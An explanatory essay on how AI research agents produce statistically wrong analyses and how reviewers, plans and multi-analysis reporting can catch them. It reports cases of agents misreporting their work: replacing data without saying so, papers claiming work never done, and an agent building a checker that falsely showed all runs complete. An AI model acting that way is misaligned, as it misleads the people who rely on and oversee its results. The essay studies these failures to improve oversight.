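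But if the simulator draws 200 unrelated scores, about 95% of the intervals will contain the true difference, and the program will pass. Someone who left the clinics out of the analysis will probably leave them out of the simulator too, and so will an agent that writes both from the same specification. Shuffling the arm labels person by person has the same limitation, because it spreads each clinic over both arms and hides the problem. Reassigning whole clinics would reveal it.

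The check therefore works best when a person who knows how the trial assigned its treatment writes the simulator without first reading the analysis.

### Cases that are harder to classify

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data influences how a model is built. Suppose a researcher wants to predict the week 12 score from 1,000 blood measurements. The program picks the 20 measurements that correlate best with the score among all 200 participants. It then splits the participants into a training group and a test group, fits a model to the training group and measures its accuracy on the test group. The code for each step may be correct, but the program used the test group's data to choose the measurements, so the reported accuracy is higher than the model would achieve on new patients.

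Selecting measurements before splitting the data is a wrong-analysis error only if the plan put the selection first, because then the code correctly implements a wrong analysis. If the plan was to split the data first, the code has a bug, which a test can catch by changing the scores in the test group and checking that the program still picks the same measurements.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two autonomous machine-learning research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for leakage. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. Even a model that had learned the true rule would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a clearly higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels during development.

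The researchers found no sign of this. But in one run, Agent Laboratory reported 71% accuracy where the limit was 70%, because it had used only part of the data. In another, it invented a synthetic dataset. Neither of the resulting papers mentioned the change. The AI Scientist v2 also cut down or replaced the data in several runs. The code may have measured accuracy correctly each time, but not on the data the researchers had asked about. Both systems date from 2025 and ran on models that are now old.

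A correctly computed metric can also measure the wrong thing. If 5% of patients have a disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is 95% accurate but finds none of the sick patients. Luo and his co-authors gave the two systems a choice of two equally reasonable metrics, one giving more weight to records with many shapes and the other to records with many colours. With errors planted in the most colourful records, the same simple model scored 66.6% on the first metric and 61.6% on the second. The systems' choices were arbitrary and sometimes depended on the order in which the instructions listed the metrics, though the systems did not seem to favour the metric with the better score. They also sometimes replaced the requested metric with another.

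An agent can also leave out a correction that its source describes. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had agents reproduce a 2022 study of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The study reported that these stars spread over about 2.7 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light years). The agents found the same general pattern but a different number.

The researchers then listed the choices that the article's methods left open: three definitions of the sample, two ways of treating the region near the galactic plane, and whether to correct the parallaxes. A parallax is the small apparent shift in a star's position as the Earth orbits the Sun, and astronomers use it to calculate distance. These choices make 12 possible analyses (3 × 2 × 2), which all ran without trouble and gave results from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one result came close to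 2.7, and that analysis included the correction.

The correction was only 0.02 milliarcseconds, but it changes the calculated distance to a star with a measured parallax of 0.125 milliarcseconds from 8 kiloparsecs to 6.9. The original article gave this value, and the agents had read it, but they didn't connect it with the later calculation until the twelve results showed how much it mattered. Leaving out the correction violated the specification if that means the whole article. If it means only the section that describes the calculation, the code met the specification and the analysis was still wrong. Wang and colleagues had chosen all twelve analyses before running any, so they did not keep trying new ones until one matched. Their preprint does not yet name the models, so it is hard to say how current agents would do.

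Two analyses can disagree without either being wrong. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave the same stock market data to 150 AI agents. To test a hypothesis about market efficiency, some agents measured autocorrelation, the tendency of one price change to predict the next. Those that used its absolute value found a median rise of 1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found a fall of 0.6%. For example, if autocorrelation goes from −0.10 to −0.12, its signed value falls but its absolute value rises. These are different estimands, or quantities to be estimated, and choosing one is an error only if the research question required the other.

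### How much analysts disagree

Human analysts also disagree, and their disagreement is the natural baseline for agents. Cui and Alexander cite a study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

In their own study of appointment records, Cui and Alexander ran most combinations of model, instructions and settings ten times. The resulting programs matched the human analyst least often when they identified reappointments and summarised them by department and year, and more often in the later regression. The regression results fell into clusters, which suggests that the models prepared the data in a few distinct ways. Setting the models' randomness control to zero did not make the results identical.

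*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a task from an earlier study, in which 73 research teams had all used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each did the task 20 times, and the paper compared their results with those of 20 human teams drawn at random. Below, an estimate counts as negative or positive only if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

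| | Estimates | Negative | Interval includes zero | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 human teams | 342 | 22.1% | 58.5% | 19.4% |
| Claude Code, 20 runs | 1,058 | 19.3% | 76.8% | 3.8% |
| Codex, 20 runs | 359 | 23.4% | 60.8% | 15.8% |

The percentages give each team or run equal weight. The most common result in all three groups was no clear effect. The agents did not settle on one standard analysis, and none of their models matched a human one on all 174 choices the researchers compared.

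The human teams' views on immigration were associated with the analyses they chose and the results they got. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to hold an anti-immigration view, the agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates barely moved. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found a stronger effect in four other settings, where agents with opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. So if a stated belief has little effect on agents' estimates in one study, that is weak evidence that it will have little effect in another.

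A spread of results shows that the instructions left open choices that affect the answer, but not which results are wrong, if any.

### Choosing an analysis after seeing the results

A p-value has its usual meaning only if the analyst would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like. If there is no effect, an analysis chosen in advance has a 5% chance of giving a p-value of 0.05 or less. Someone who tries 15 independent analyses and reports the one with the lowest p-value has a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵). That p-value is wrong even if the code for the reported analysis is correct, because the calculation doesn't account for the other 14 analyses.

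*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) tested four agents on simulated data in which every true effect was zero, asking them for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, the lowest rate of the four. GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate was 98%. The wording invites agents to search for a finding, so these rates don't apply to an agent given a precise request. But an agent can produce a false positive without deliberately looking for one, if it tries several versions of an analysis and revises them after seeing the output.

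They also propose a correction that would be impractical with human analysts. The researcher resets the agent, runs it again on random subsets of the data, and records how often it picks the same analysis. Suppose that, compared with its overall rate, the agent picks that analysis twice as often when the p-value is as small as the reported one. By Bayes' rule, p-values that small appear among its reported analyses twice as often as they should, so a reported 0.03 should be corrected to 0.06. In one application to the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

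In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. But it assumes that each analysis would have a valid p-value if chosen in advance. The trial program that ignores clinics does not meet this condition, so the correction would leave its p-value too small even if the agent had never searched.

Each of the two systems that Luo and colleagues tested used an internal score to choose which experiment to report. The researchers reversed the ranking of five experiments on the test data, so that the one with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Both systems tended to favour experiments with good test results, even when the other results were poor. This inflates the reported accuracy, as repeated use of a holdout set does.

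A conclusion can also change while the estimates stay much the same. Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to try several defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. With this instruction, the share of Claude Code's runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the distribution of its estimates hardly changed. Codex's share rose only from 15% to 25%. Claude Code also used clustered standard errors, which allow for similarities within groups such as countries or clinics, less often with the instruction than without it (19.5% against 35.9%). A test suite that checked the regressions would have passed in both cases.

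### Fixing the estimand and the plan before coding

If a researcher specifies the whole analysis before anyone sees the data, there is nothing left to select. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that this removes the problem with p-values but also gives up much of the flexibility that makes agents useful. For the trial, the plan would state the estimand, specify that the researchers assigned whole clinics, and give a method for the standard error that accounts for this. It would also define what result would count as support for the treatment.

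Some evidence suggests that a plan helps. In Zhang and colleagues' study, programs succeeded far more often with a reference design than with the models' own designs. Specifying only the estimand helps less. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), each agent received a hypothesis, a dataset and the main estimand, and chose everything else. The results still varied about as much as those of human analysts, according to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which summarises the study.

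A plan has to be very detailed to determine a number. Alizadeh and colleagues asked their agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published study. With a description of the methods but no code, Claude Code got the sign and significance right for 69% of them and Codex for 78%, but the agents reproduced about 1% or fewer exactly. With the original code, they reproduced everything except one misprint in the article. For example, neither the article nor its supplement explained how to treat 999,996, which meant "no answer" in the income data.

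Agents also depart from plans. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories. Each scientist proposed one or more unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions that a good follow-up had to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, with those conditions in their instructions. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. The check includes whether the reported values come from recorded output and whether the code matches the described method, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which uses the same papers.

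| Problem | Papers, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Required methods or protocol not followed | 120 |
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| Paper claims work that the agent never did | 68 |
| Agent used held-out data during development | 23 |

These are not counts of wrong-analysis errors, because when a paper and its code use different methods, the code may have the better one, and a false claim is a different kind of failure. The grading was also strict, since a paper failed if it missed one condition. But a reader who checked only that the code ran correctly would have missed most of these problems. Newer models did much better on integrity. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers and had no mismatches between paper and code, though it too never met all the scientists' conditions.

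In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that started the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of expected experiments from that program instead of the plan. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

A rule for drawing conclusions is also a weaker safeguard when the agent writes it. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, 11 of Claude Code's 20 ordinary plans included a rule for what would count as support for the hypothesis, and Claude Code declared support in none of those 11 runs. When the instructions asked for supporting results, it included such a rule in only eight plans, and still declared support in at least six of those eight runs. Human teams also departed from their plans, running on average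 1.8 times as many models as their registered designs implied.

A plan can also be wrong. If the trial's plan doesn't mention clinics, committing to it early locks in the error. Writing the plan early still helps because a statistician can read a one-page plan before the results exist, when nobody has a reason to prefer one standard error to another.

### Reconstructing the analysis from the code

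A reader can also start from the code and write down in plain language what it computes. For the trial program, part of the description might read: "The standard error uses the variance of the individual scores in each arm and treats all participants as independent. The program does not use the clinic column." Someone who knows that the trial assigned whole clinics to arms would see the problem there, but might well miss it in the formula.

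Hammad and Nojiri (2026) developed a version of this for particle physics in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*. One agent traces each quantity in the request back through the code to the original data, noting every selection and formula on the way. Another compares this account with the request and lists mismatches and hidden assumptions for a person to read. Before any code exists, a further agent picks out up to three ambiguous phrases in the request and offers two interpretations of each.

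The comparison finds differences between the code and the request, so if the request is for a standard error and doesn't mention clinics, the code matches it and an automatic comparison may well find nothing. Hammad and Nojiri tried their method on collider analyses, where they could give the system a library of standard functions and known ambiguities. A one-off statistical analysis in another field would have no such library unless somebody wrote one.

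Luo and colleagues provide evidence that readers need more than the paper to detect flaws in AI-written research. They had a language model judge whether such research contained one of four flaws, including leakage and selection on test results. The model was right 51% of the time from the finished paper alone and 74% of the time with the code and the logs of what the agent had done. The logs matter because the final code contains only the analysis that the agent kept, not the others it tried.

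### Expert review

A specialist may recognise a wrong analysis without a reference answer. Lee and colleagues used a language model, GPT-6 Astra, to grade the 135 papers against the scientists' conditions, and compared some of the grades with the scientists' own opinions. Each scientist in the comparison read three AI-written follow-ups to one of their own papers without knowing which agent had written them.

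The grader agreed with the scientists on all 41 judgements about whether a paper had achieved its stated goal, but less often on the papers' weaknesses. The scientists raised 133 major weaknesses of the kind a journal reviewer would point out. The written conditions covered 94% of these, and the grader agreed with the scientists on 83% of those covered. The scientists also made 73 criticisms of the papers' scientific quality. The conditions covered 75% of these, and the grader agreed on 64% of those covered. Fixed criteria therefore work well for anticipated problems, but an expert who reads the finished work notices problems the criteria leave out.

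This doesn't show how often experts miss wrong analyses, because the study treated their opinions as correct. Experts do miss some. The original Moorfields analysis made the clinic error on a smaller scale by treating a patient's two eyes as unrelated. The reviewer also needs the right information. A statistician who sees only the trial's two tables can tell that there are clinics, but not that the researchers assigned treatment by clinic.

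An AI review that accepts several analyses as defensible also gives no reason to prefer one result to another. *ForkSCOPE* reports that 86% of the analyses in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* passed an independent AI review of their validity, yet they varied as much as analyses by humans.

### Reporting several defensible analyses

When more than one analysis is reasonable, a researcher can run them all and report the range. The twelve astronomy results are more informative than the single match at 2.7 kiloparsecs because they show that the answer depends on a few choices. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, one choice per hypothesis explained up to 95% of the variation between agents, so readers could focus on that choice. Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis several times, with models from at least two companies, and looking at the whole distribution of results.

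Agents make this inexpensive, but repeated runs do not cover all the reasonable analyses. Some choices human researchers had proposed for the stock market data never appeared in the agents' analyses. In the immigration study, human teams varied the set of countries more than the agents did, and two models specified by Codex typically shared more choices than two specified by humans. A list of choices drawn up in advance can also be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* sorted 1,120 decisions from AI analyses into such a list and found that about a third didn't fit. In at least one example, an unlisted decision changed the conclusion.

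The range can also mislead if all the analyses in it share a mistake. Someone could run the trial analysis in ten ways, varying how they handle missing scores and extreme values, and get a significant difference in nearly all of them. If all ten ignored the clinics, their agreement would not be evidence that the standard error was right.
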